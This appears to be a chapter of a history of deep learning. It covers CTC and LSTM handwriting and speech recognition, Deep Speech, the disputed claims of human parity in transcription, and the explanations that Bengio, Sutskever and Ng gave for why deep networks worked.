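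At each step the network gives a probability to every letter and to one extra symbol, the blank, which means "no letter here". To turn a path of symbols into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Suppose there are only two steps, the letter "a" has a probability of 0.6 at the first and 0.5 at the second, and the blank has the remaining probability at each.

| Path | Probability | Text |
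|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| a, blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| blank, a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | a |
| blank, blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | (empty) |

The probability of the text "a" is the sum of the probabilities of the three paths that spell it, 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Training raises this sum and lets the network place the letter at either step. The blank also makes double letters possible, since "a, blank, a" spells "aa" while "a, a" spells only "a".

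No computer could list all the paths for real data. A ten-letter word without double letters has about 4 × 10^21 paths over 100 steps. CTC avoids listing them by using the forward-backward algorithm. For each step and each position in the transcript, the program adds up the probabilities of all the partial paths that have reached that position, using the sums from the previous step. The ten-letter word has 21 positions, counting the possible blanks around and between the letters, so one pass through the 100 steps takes only 2,100 sums.

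In 2009, LSTM networks that Graves and Schmidhuber had trained with CTC won three connected handwriting contests, for French, Arabic and Farsi, at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition. The method suited cursive, where letters run together, because it did not have to separate the letters first, a step that introduces mistakes a program cannot undo later. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) wrote in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* that the combination of LSTM and CTC had proved especially effective for cursive handwriting but had so far made little impact on speech.

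### Digits and Chinese characters

Once characters have been separated, recognizing them is an ordinary image problem. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber applied convolutional networks to it in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (February 2012), eight months before AlexNet's win. They trained the networks on GPUs without unsupervised pretraining.

For the MNIST digits, they trained 35 networks and averaged the predictions. Five networks trained on the original images, and five on each of six versions in which every digit was rescaled to a particular width. The individual networks had an average error of 0.44%, while their combined predictions had an error of 0.23%, or 23 mistakes in 10,000 digits. The group cited an estimate of about 0.2% for people. Many of the 23 misclassified digits had broken or strange strokes or a wrong label, and in 20 cases the second guess was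 right. An earlier committee of convolutional networks had reached 0.27%, so the new record meant four fewer mistakes, and MNIST left little room for further improvement.

Chinese characters were a better test. The dataset had 3,755 of them, with handwriting from 240 people for training and another 60 for testing. The network's error was 6.5%, against 10.01% for the best earlier method. A second version of the test supplied pen positions instead of images. The group drew the positions as pictures, which discards the order of the strokes, and still reduced the error from 7.61% to 5.61%. Every earlier method on this dataset had started by extracting features, whereas the network worked from raw pixels. Cireşan and colleagues could train a network in a few days with their GPU program, and estimated that the training would have taken more than a year without it.

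"Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification" (2012) claimed that traditional methods could not match people at recognizing handwritten digits or traffic signs and that its "biologically plausible" networks could. The claim was limited to those tasks, and the paper's results for Latin letters show how much an error rate depends on how a task is defined. The networks misclassified 21% of letters when upper and lower case counted as different classes and 7.4% when case did not matter, partly because nobody can reliably tell a single handwritten "o" from an "O".

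### A network that wrote by hand

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, used LSTM to produce handwriting instead of reading it. He trained a network only to predict the next movement of a pen, using data from 221 people who had written on a whiteboard that tracked the pen. Each data point gave the pen's horizontal and vertical movement since the last point, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the writer then lifted the pen.

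The network predicted a probability distribution for the pen's next movement instead of a single best guess, because after a letter the pen might go to any of several places, and their average could be a spot that no writer would choose. The distribution combined 20 overlapping two-dimensional bell curves. Each curve needed six numbers for its position, shape and weight, and one more number gave the chance of lifting the pen, for a total of 121. To write, the program picked a movement at random from this distribution, fed it back in as the next input and repeated the process, taking about 700 steps for an average line.

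This first network wrote convincing strokes and common short words such as "of" and "the", but also nonexistent words such as "eald" and "bryoes". To make it write a given text, Graves added what he called a soft window, a set of weights that picks out the letters near the current place in the text. At each step the network computes how far to slide the window, which can only move forward. During training, the network learns to match the pen movements to the text without being given the number of movements each letter needs.

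The network could also imitate a particular person's handwriting without retraining. Graves first gave it a real sample of the person's writing, together with its text, and then had it continue with new words. The memory cells still held information about the slant, size and joining of the letters, so the new writing resembled the sample. Graves noted that this worked better with samples from the training data than with new ones. He could also make the writing neater by favoring more probable pen movements. At the extreme, every sample came out nearly the same, in a regular "average handwriting" that was easier to read than most real handwriting.

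Graves's evidence that the samples looked real was informal. He ran what he called "blind taste tests" during his talks and concluded, without giving counts, that people could not tell at least some samples from real handwriting. The network also made mistakes that a person would not, such as leaving out or garbling letters, especially in rare words. *WriteViT* (2025), a paper on a newer method, still calls the work seminal but describes a later shift toward generating images of handwriting. Cameras and scanners supply such images easily, and recurrent networks are hard to speed up because they process steps in order.

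Graves applied the same method to text. He trained a network with 21.3 million weights on 96 million bytes of Wikipedia, to predict one byte at a time. It then generated pages with headings, links and invented names, but the sentences made no sense. General-purpose language models learn in the same way, so in hindsight this half of the paper looks more important than the handwriting. In 2013 Graves proposed speech synthesis as a next step, along with a better understanding of the network's internal representation and a way to extract labels from sequences automatically, but he did not mention general intelligence.

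### What a deep network replaced in speech recognition

Speech researchers already had a method that worked. A typical program cut a recording into short overlapping frames, one every hundredth of a second, and reduced each frame to a list of numbers that engineers had designed to discard irrelevant information. Several separate models then turned the frames into words:

- A hidden Markov model (HMM) represented speech as a chain of states that a speaker passes through. Each state stood for part of a phoneme, a basic sound such as the "k" in "cat", between particular neighboring sounds. The program could not observe the states and had to infer them.
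- A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a sum of bell-shaped curves, gave the likelihood that a state would produce the numbers in a given frame.
- A pronunciation dictionary connected phonemes to words.
- A language model gave the probability of each sequence of words, based on counts from a large body of text.

The program searched for the sentence with the best combined score.

At first deep networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) described the change on behalf of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The network took several neighboring frames of sound as input and gave the probability of each of thousands of HMM states given that sound. An HMM needs the likelihood of the sound given the state, so the program divides the network's probability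 by the fraction of frames in which the state occurs. If the network gives a state a probability of 0.2 and that state occurs in 1% of frames, its score is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20.

Everything else stayed in place. Training the network required a label for every frame, and researchers produced these labels by using the old GMM system to align the recordings with their transcripts.

Hinton and colleagues explained the advantage of neural networks over Gaussian mixtures by comparing speech to points near the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model can describe all those points with a few numbers, but a Gaussian mixture needs a great many bell-shaped curves to cover the surface. They thought speech had a similarly simple underlying structure, because a speaker produces it by controlling a fairly small number of things. A network could find that structure in a long stretch of sound, while a Gaussian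 mixture used its data inefficiently.

In the early 1990s, researchers predicted HMM states using networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, but the gain was too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. By 2012 they had faster hardware, networks with many hidden layers, and the layer-by-layer pretraining introduced in 2006. The new networks worked well on the small TIMIT dataset, and then on five tasks with large vocabularies, where they were competitive with highly tuned Gaussian mixture systems and sometimes beat them by a wide margin. Three large companies and a university had together shown that deep networks worked for speech while vision researchers in Florence were still asking whether anyone but Krizhevsky could make such a network work.

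The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the program writes "turn lights of", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2 / 4 = 50%. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reduced the rate on a set of recorded phone calls by about a third, from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with a neural network. The comparison was fair because the Gaussian mixtures had received discriminative training, which adjusts them to tell the right answer from wrong ones, and both systems made a single pass over the recordings without adapting to the speaker.

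Ordinary users soon noticed the change. Bengio wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that the first deep-learning products for understanding speech appeared in 2012, and he gave Google Now, a phone assistant, as an example. He added that he rarely typed messages anymore.

### From sound directly to text

In March 2013, Graves and colleagues wrote that recurrent networks had so far performed disappointingly in speech recognition. To improve the results, they stacked several LSTM layers and trained the networks with CTC to map sound directly to phonemes, without an HMM. On TIMIT, the phoneme error rate fell from 23.9% with one layer to 18.4% with five. The number of weights could not explain the gain, because a single wide layer with 3.8 million weights had an error rate of 23.0%, while three narrower layers with the same number of weights had 18.6%.

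The best network had an error rate of 17.7%, which they believed was the lowest on record. It included a second network that predicted each phoneme from the ones before it. They ran each experiment only once, on 24 test speakers, so small differences mean little, but the effect of depth was large. Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, had reached 24.6% with a single recurrent network five years earlier, and the improvement since then came from stacking components that already existed.

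*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), from the Chinese internet company Baidu, moved from recognizing phonemes to producing transcripts. The system dispensed with the pronunciation dictionary and, in the paper's words, with "even the concept of a 'phoneme.'" Its network output letters, spaces, apostrophes and CTC's blank. Only one of its five hidden layers was recurrent, because the steps in a recurrent layer have to run one after another. It used no LSTM cells, because their gates would have added work to every step.

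Deep Speech still had a separate language model because its network spelled words as they sounded. In one example, the network produced "arther n tickets for the game". The language model, built from 220 million phrases of web text, helped the program find "are there any tickets for the game". Transcribed recordings are much scarcer than text, so the language model could be trained on words that were rare or absent in the network's training recordings.

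Baidu collected 5,000 hours of speech from 9,600 people reading aloud and added about 2,400 hours from existing datasets. To prepare the system for noise, the team mixed the recordings with many short clips of other sounds. People also change their voices in noisy places, so the team played noise through headphones to some speakers as they read. Training with the mixed-in noise reduced the error rate on noisy test recordings from 28.7% to 22.6%.

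Results on a standard set of phone calls show how much the approach depended on data. The conventional system in the comparison combined a deep network with a hidden Markov model (HMM), and Hannun and colleagues took its figures from earlier work.

| Training data | Conventional system | Deep Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 hours (conventional), 2,300 hours (Deep Speech) | 19.9% | 16.0% |

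With 300 hours of training speech, systems that kept the HMM were more accurate than Deep Speech. With about 2,000 hours, Deep Speech had an error rate of 16.0% on the full test set, compared with a previous published best of 18.4%, although its figure came from averaging four networks. Its scores on the full set and the harder half imply an error rate of about 12.7% on the easier half, where another system had reached 10.4%.

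Baidu also compared Deep Speech with four commercial products on a noisy test set it had built. Deep Speech had a word error rate of 19.1%, while Google's service, the best of the four, had 30.5%. The test set had only 82 noisy recordings from a few speakers, and Baidu had designed its training data for exactly these conditions.

A year later Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, used almost the same design for English and Mandarin. The English network had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and 100 million weights. The Mandarin network's output layer produced Chinese characters instead of letters. The team said it wanted a single engine that could learn a new language from scratch "without dramatic changes", as a child does. The design came close to that aim, but each language still needed its own training on thousands of hours of recordings.

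With more training data, the word error rate in one experiment fell from 29.2% at 120 hours of English speech to 13.8% at 1,200 hours and 8.5% at 12,000. Amodei and colleagues estimated that the rate fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase, and concluded that a speech system would keep improving with more labeled data. Baidu researchers later measured this pattern across several tasks.

The team paid workers on Mechanical Turk to transcribe the same English test recordings and kept the better of two attempts at each one.

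| English test | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 set) | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |

The network made fewer errors than the workers on clearly read speech, but almost twice as many in real noise. The two nearly tied on Indian accents, but most of the workers were in the United States, and listeners from India would probably have done much better. In Mandarin, the system made slightly fewer errors than a group of five people working together, 3.7% against 4.0%, but the test had only 100 short phrases.

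### The claim of human parity

Conversation is harder to transcribe than speech read aloud, because people hesitate, interrupt each other and correct themselves. In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that a Microsoft system had transcribed conversation as accurately as professionals. The test set dated from 2000 and had two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

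Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing recorded phone calls, but Microsoft could trace the figure only to a "personal communication." To get a better estimate, the team added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly work of a commercial transcription company. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. They heard the same short segments as the speech recognition program, one side of the conversation at a time.

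The paper's February 2017 revision reports error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome for the transcribers, and 5.8% and 11.0% for the program. Each part contains about 21,000 words, so the program made about 20 fewer errors on Switchboard. Both tended to make similar mistakes, such as missing or adding short words like "I" and "and". The main exception was that the program often wrote "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on, where the speaker had said "uh" to keep talking.

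Microsoft's system kept the HMM and the pronunciation dictionary, so it was not end-to-end. It combined the outputs of several convolutional and LSTM networks with several language models. No single network with the same language models had an error rate below 6.4% on Switchboard. The system that held the record for conversational speech in 2016 therefore still used the old framework, with neural networks in most of its parts.

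Five months later, IBM, a competitor of Microsoft, measured the human error rate again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers work on the same recordings and a fourth, senior transcriber review the results. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's program had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, which were better than those of Microsoft's program and Microsoft's transcribers, but worse than those of IBM's best transcriber. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

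Microsoft's program had matched professional transcribers doing their ordinary work, but not the more careful ones IBM tested. IBM chose its transcribers for the quality of their past work, and their first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recording. This made little difference on Switchboard, where they had error rates of 5.3% to 6.1% before the review. On CallHome, the same people had rates of 6.9% to 8.7%, far below the 11.3% of Microsoft's transcribers, mainly because they left out fewer words. Microsoft had itself suggested that pressure to work fast might explain its transcribers' omissions.

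The Switchboard test also favored the programs, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues noted that their networks were very good at memorizing the speech patterns of people they had trained on. Microsoft's team limited its conclusion to "this task" and later gave the journal version of its paper a more modest title, which *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites as "Toward human parity in conversational speech recognition".

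### Was 2012 too late a starting date?

Handwriting and speech provide the best argument against starting the period with AlexNet, because from a speech researcher's point of view, computer vision was catching up in 2012. LSTM networks won handwriting contests in 2009, and Microsoft greatly improved recognition of phone calls in 2011. The four speech groups published their joint article in November 2012, a month after the Florence workshop, but the work it described did not depend on AlexNet's example.

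Neural networks were already producing good results in handwriting and speech recognition before 2012, but the handwriting contests did not persuade speech researchers to adopt LSTM, and the speech results on phone calls did not persuade vision researchers to give up hand-designed features. In speech recognition, the deep network at first replaced only one part of a larger system, so people who worked on the other parts could carry on as before. Most of the change to recurrent and end-to-end systems came after 2012. The earlier results still matter for judging what individual researchers said, because Hinton's speech collaborators had several years of good results behind them when most vision researchers had seen only one.

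The argument about dates is also about credit. In Scientific American, Bengio dated deep learning's turnaround to 2005 and gave much of the credit to his own Canadian group. He mentioned "several advances" that let recurrent networks store information for longer, but didn't name LSTM or Schmidhuber. He also referred to theoretical work he published with two colleagues in 1994 on why such networks forget. Hochreiter had analyzed the same problem in a 1991 thesis under Schmidhuber. In his 2015 critique of the *Nature* review, Schmidhuber complained of similar omissions and traced deep learning back to Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

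Schmidhuber's complaint has merit, though a magazine article has little room for credits. His group developed LSTM and CTC and won contests with them before the Canadian researchers had comparable results in handwriting. But the breakthrough in speech between 2009 and 2012 came from Toronto and the three companies, which used non-recurrent networks and the Canadian group's pretraining. By 2013 the rival groups were sharing people and methods. Graves had moved from Schmidhuber's group to Hinton's, where he, Hinton and Mohamed applied LSTM and CTC to speech. A year later Baidu built Deep Speech using CTC.

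## How did researchers explain their own success?

By 2015 the same training procedure had produced the best systems for labeling photographs, reading handwriting and transcribing speech. Its developers had to explain why it worked on such different data, and why it had disappointed people twenty years earlier. Their answers also implied predictions. A researcher who thought networks succeeded because they imitate quick perception, for example, had little reason to expect them to write proofs.

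### Features that combine

In their *Nature* review of May 2015, LeCun and colleagues gave most of the credit to learned features, an approach they called representation learning. A simple classifier can only draw a flat boundary between two classes, so it needs features that already separate a Samoyed from a white wolf. A support vector machine with a general-purpose measure of similarity does not need hand-designed features, but it generalizes poorly far from its training examples. They argued that a deep network can generalize well there because its features are distributed and layered.

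In a distributed representation, many features describe an input at once, and each can be present or absent regardless of the others. Ten yes-or-no features can therefore describe 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. In his 2016 lecture *Foundations and Challenges of Deep Learning*, Bengio used photographs of people as an example. One unit detects glasses, another tells women from men, and another detects children. If each detector needs 100 training photographs, ten detectors need at most 1,000, while a method that treats every combination as a separate case needs 100 for each combination, or 102,400. With 20 features, the figures are 2,000 and about 105 million.

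Many older methods treat cases separately. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and stores an answer for each, so the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Each feature detector in a neural network divides the whole input space in two. Three cuts across a plane can make seven regions, and with more inputs and more units the number grows exponentially. In Bengio's example, a network could therefore recognize glasses on a chubby girl in yellow shoes without having seen that combination.

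Layers also reduce how much a network has to learn, because each layer builds its features from those in the layer below. A network that has learned to detect edges can reuse those detectors for different shapes, and its shape detectors for different objects.

The same reasoning applied to language. Older language models counted short sequences of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 sequences of five, so most of them never occur in the training text, and the models couldn't use their counts for "Tuesday" to predict anything about "Wednesday". A network that learns to predict the next word turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Some of what it learns from sentences about Sweden therefore also applies to Norway.

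All of this depends on the right kind of data. If glasses looked entirely different on children, a single glasses detector would fail. Bengio said that deep learning is no better than any other method across all conceivable problems, and that it works because "we are incredibly lucky" to live in a world that composition can describe. He cited an experiment from Antonio Torralba's laboratory at MIT, which trained a network only to name kinds of places, such as beaches and offices, and then asked people to examine its hidden units. Many of the units responded to things that people could name, such as animals, tables or lighting.

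That experiment showed that training can find meaningful features, but Bengio offered no independent way to measure how compositional a dataset is. When a listener asked about data without this structure, he replied that he knew of no network that worked really well on such data and would like to hear of one. Without an independent measure, the explanation is hard to test, because any network's success can be taken as evidence that its data were compositional.

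### A tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, who had moved from Toronto to Google, had another explanation, which started from the speed of the brain. He presented it in December 2014 at the NIPS conference in Montreal. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, a set of course slides adapted from Sutskever's, gives the steps under the title "The Deep Learning Hypothesis":

1. A neuron in the brain fires at most 100 times a second.
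2. People can solve simple perceptual tasks in 0.1 seconds, so their neurons fire at most ten times in sequence.
3. Each layer of a network is one step of a parallel computation.
4. A big network with ten layers can therefore do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

The argument is that suitable weights exist. If even one person can do a task in a tenth of a second, that person's brain already has the necessary connections, and a network could in principle copy them. In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (January 2015), Sutskever added that the network wouldn't have to be impossibly large, since the brain isn't. He relied on gradient descent and a large labeled dataset to find the weights.

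Sutskever was already making this argument in 2013. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a summary of talks he and Jeffrey Dean gave that year, reports that both were confident that large ten-layer networks could match people at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds. In an interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), Sutskever called it "an old argument" that he had seen in a paper from the early 1980s, and said it had motivated his work with Krizhevsky on AlexNet. Five years later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said he had become convinced in 2010 or 2011, after a fellow researcher, James Martens, trained a ten-layer network from scratch. These later accounts rely on his memory.

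The weakest step in Sutskever's argument is its comparison of real and artificial neurons. A real neuron might compute more in a single firing than an artificial one can. A forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), calls the argument "extraordinarily dubious" because it treats the two as equivalent. Sutskever had already acknowledged this possibility in January 2015, when he wrote that his conclusion was "not scientific fact" because real neurons might turn out to be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less. He called the conclusion a plausible hypothesis.

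In a December 2024 lecture, transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever explained that the argument specified ten layers because researchers knew how to train networks of that depth at the time, and that with more layers "you could do more". By January 2015 the best object-recognition networks already had 20 to 25 layers, and ResNet went much deeper later that year. A suitable ten-layer network may still exist, but these results suggest that researchers could find good weights more easily in deeper networks, which the argument from the brain didn't address.

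### From perception to translation

In the same 2014 talk, Sutskever presented a system for translation, a task that takes people much longer than a tenth of a second. Existing networks were poorly suited to it. CTC, the training method used for speech, assumes that the output follows the order of the input, but translators constantly reorder words. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) avoided this assumption in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* by using a pair of LSTM networks.

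The encoder network reads an English sentence one word at a time and outputs nothing. After the last word, its state is a list of 8,000 numbers, v, which has to represent the whole sentence. The decoder network starts from v and gives each of 80,000 French words a probability of coming first. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder to get probabilities for the next one, and continues until the decoder produces a marker for the end of the sentence. The probability of a whole translation y_1, ..., y_T is the product

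p(y_1 | v) × p(y_2 | v, y_1) × ... × p(y_T | v, y_1, ..., y_{T−1})

Suppose the decoder gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "chat" 0.8, "dort" 0.6 and the end marker 0.9. The translation "le chat dort" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the correct translations. It used 12 million sentence pairs and took about ten days on eight GPUs. A likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence, so when translating, the program keeps several of the most probable partial sentences at every step, 12 in the best version.

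The most effective trick was to feed in the English sentence backward. If a three-word sentence a b c has the translation A B C, then in the normal order, a b c A B C, every word is three places from its translation. In the reversed order, c b a A B C, the distances are one, three and five. The average is still three, but a is now next to A, and training can start from that easy connection.

BLEU, the usual score for translation, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more of the words and short phrases in the output match a human translation. The older systems in the comparison were phrase-based, meaning they built a sentence from the translations of short phrases.

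| English-to-French system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM pair, normal word order | 26.2 |
| One LSTM pair, reversed word order | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM pairs combined, reversed word order | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with the LSTMs helping to choose among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Best system in the 2014 contest | 37.0 |

The five combined networks beat the baseline but not the best existing system. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) therefore overstated the result by saying that the score matched the best published results of other methods. The networks also could not produce words outside their vocabulary, so they replaced the surname of an Audi board member, Hackenberg, with a placeholder. Still, a system with almost no built-in knowledge of language came within about two points of one that specialists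 had refined for years.

LeCun and colleagues called the encoder's final state a "thought vector", and wrote that the success of such a naive method raised "serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like symbolic expressions and rules of inference. But the translations were scored with BLEU, which counts matching phrases, and a program can match many phrases without understanding the sentence. The result therefore supports the claim that translation doesn't need hand-written rules more strongly than it supports their claim about understanding.

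### Tasks that take longer than a second

In November 2016, Andrew Ng offered executives a similar rule. He had been the founding lead of Google's deep-learning team and now ran Baidu's AI group of about 1,200 people. Ng (2016) wrote in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than one second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behavior on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts.

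Ng's rule allowed ten times as long as Sutskever's and had a different basis. Sutskever reasoned from neurons to what a network could compute, while Ng generalized from products, nearly all of which used supervised learning to turn some input A quickly into a simple response B. Ng added that these systems need enormous numbers of examples, which for speech meant tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio, and that human intelligence does much more than turn A into B.

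Both men were describing what networks could do, and neither rule implies that networks can't do tasks that take people longer. But a reader could easily take such a rule as a limit, and Ng sometimes encouraged this. An undated Samsung Catalyst report of one of his talks gives the one-second rule shortly after his advice that advances in AGI were too distant to worry about.

When Ng published his rule, it was already failing as a limit on what networks could do. Karpathy had needed about a minute for each ImageNet picture, and by 2015 networks made fewer mistakes than he had. People also need more than a second to translate a sentence. In these cases, people spent most of the extra time looking things up or working through a sequence, while a network could store the knowledge in its weights or take one step per word. Sutskever's system took about 50 steps to translate a 25-word sentence into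 another 25 words, far more than the ten steps in his hypothesis.

The game of Go fits the rule better. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol eight months before Ng's article, at a game in which professionals may think about a move for many minutes. Its networks suggested promising moves and judged positions, much as an expert does at a glance, but a separate search program looked ahead through possible continuations. Someone who believed that networks supply quick judgment and that deliberation must come from elsewhere could cite AlphaGo as an example.

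There were also quick tasks that nobody could automate. A person may see in under a second that a party guest is embarrassed, and why. That judgment draws on years of experience with people, and no company had a labeled dataset of such experience. Ng's rule therefore depended heavily on its condition about data, and less than it seemed to on the number of seconds.

Sutskever's argument set no limit, in principle, on how many steps of thought a network could reproduce. He wrote in reply to a comment on his January 2015 essay that a network with 10,000 layers could in principle carry out any parallel algorithm that takes fewer than 10,000 steps. At 100 steps a second, that corresponds to 100 seconds of human thought. By the same arithmetic, ResNet's 152 layers were enough for about a second and a half of thought, but ResNet could only label pictures because its training examples taught it nothing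 else. The argument implied that slow thinking would need more steps and suitable training data, but it did not imply that a different kind of machine was needed.

### Data, computers and craft

The simplest explanation was that earlier researchers lacked the means to succeed. In his January 2015 essay, Sutskever cited the familiar shortages of data and computing power, and added that nobody in the 1980s knew how to train a deep network.

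Deep networks were hard to train partly because, for years, researchers started them from small random weights, a choice that works well for shallow networks. The effects of the layers multiply. If the initial weights halve the signal at each layer, a two-layer network passes on a quarter of it and a ten-layer network about a thousandth, which is too little to learn from. Many people wrongly concluded that gradient descent could not train deep networks.

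Much of the practical knowledge of deep learning passed from person to person. According to Gradient Flow, Sutskever spoke in 2013 of an "oral tradition" of tricks that were hard to learn from papers and best learned by working with someone experienced. Two years later, he thought the difficulty was exaggerated and published 13 pieces of advice that he believed covered everything. Ng still named talent and data as the two scarce resources in AI. He included data because a leading team could copy a rival's software within a year or two but could rarely obtain its data.

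Guerzhoy's 2016 course slides state that with a large enough network, labeled training set and budget for GPUs, "success is guaranteed". They add that unsupervised learning, which does without labels, "is still very hard". The guarantee therefore covered only tasks for which someone could supply many correct answers. When Sutskever returned to it in the 2024 lecture, he called it arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that bigger networks and more data keep producing better results. But he spoke only of a very big dataset and a very big network, without specifying labels.

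### Why did it work at all?

The recipe described when deep learning worked but did not fully explain why. Sutskever used a counting argument to try to show that overfitting need not be a problem. He relied on a theorem that he attributed to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. According to the theorem, if the number of candidate functions is finite, training error will be close to test error once the number of training examples exceeds the logarithm of the number of candidates by a small factor. A computer stores each weight in 32 bits, so a network with N weights has at most 2^(32N) different settings, and about 32N examples are enough. If only four bits of each weight matter, about 4N examples are enough.

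For AlexNet's 60 million weights, the formula requires 1.9 billion images, or 240 million under the generous assumption, but the contest supplied 1.2 million. The theorem gives a condition that guarantees success, but AlexNet, the most famous success of the period, did not meet it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Sutskever called the theory "very incomplete" because large networks can avoid overfitting even with fewer examples than weights.

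Researchers also could not explain why gradient descent found good weights. In the worst case the problem is intractable even for a network with three hidden units, but Sutskever said the method "just solves it in practice". He suspected that real data contain easy patterns that help a network find harder ones. He tested this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity has no easy pattern to start from, because no single digit gives any hint of the answer. He trained networks successfully on strings of 25 and 29 digits but never on 31. The experiment was small and informal, and he said he was not claiming that the longer task was impossible.

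Sutskever and his co-authors were also surprised by their translation system, which they had expected to fail on long sentences. Its performance did not decline on sentences of up to about 35 words. They admitted that they had no complete explanation of why reversing the word order of the input sentences helped so much.

In the comments under Sutskever's essay, he and Bengio disagreed about why deep networks worked. Bengio objected that Sutskever's reasons would apply equally well to kernel machines, such as the support vector machine. He argued that deep networks differed in their ability to generalize to new combinations of features. Sutskever replied that shallow models cannot carry out a computation of many steps, however well they are trained. He wrote "I don't know the answer" about why deep networks suit the problems people care about. He guessed that humans and animals could not solve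 these problems either if no efficient program existed for them, but called this "idle speculation". Bengio was "not 100% sure" why his own assumption about independent features worked so well.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, first circulated in August 2016, the physicists Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) tried to answer a question they described as "still not fully understood". A black-and-white picture with a million pixels, each with 256 shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. A table of how likely each is to show a cat would need more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with millions of weights sort such pictures well. Lin and colleagues argued that this is possible because the laws of physics produce only a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all imaginable data. For example, physical influences are mostly local and the same laws hold everywhere, which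 is why a convolutional network can apply one small filter across a whole image.

They also proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^n units to multiply n numbers, which is 1,024 for ten numbers. A deep network can multiply them two at a time with about four units for each multiplication, or roughly 36 in all. This gave Bengio's "luck" a possible source outside machine learning. But the paper covers what networks can represent and how efficiently, not how they learn, so it left the success of gradient descent unexplained.

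### Reasoning as a separate problem

These explanations were strongest for recognition. Bengio's features described what is in a picture, Sutskever's hypothesis started from what people perceive at a glance, and Ng's rule covered simple responses. Their accounts could explain why a network recognized a face, but not how a network would plan a journey or check a proof. LeCun and colleagues credited neural networks with the "fast 'intuitive' inference" behind effortless common sense, and treated deliberate reasoning as something still to be added.

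Their closing page described what they thought was missing. They expected unsupervised learning to become far more important, because people and animals learn mostly by observing the world rather than by being told the name of every object. They wanted vision systems that choose where to look, and language systems that attend to one part of a document at a time. They wrote that major progress in AI would ultimately come from systems that combine representation learning with "complex reasoning", which would require new methods to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols.

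By 2015, researchers had made the first attempts at neural networks that could reason. A neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read from and write to, had learned to sort a list. A memory network had correctly answered questions such as "where is Frodo now?" about a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*. These were toy problems, and a careful reader had good reason to consider reasoning unsolved. The case that it needed a fundamentally different method was weaker, since the new systems learned by backpropagation like all the others.

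In 2024, Sutskever described the division in much the same way. In remarks quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he said that deep learning had been "replicating human intuition", which he linked to what the brain does in 0.1 seconds, and that reasoning was only then showing early signs. His views were less settled in 2015, when he told Beyer in their interview that deep networks had succeeded because they perform more steps in sequence than shallow ones, and that models capable of still more steps should do even better. He saw a beginning in attention, a mechanism that lets a network run for longer and choose which part of its input to use at each step. Ng, writing a year later for people who had to decide what to buy, saw "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence.

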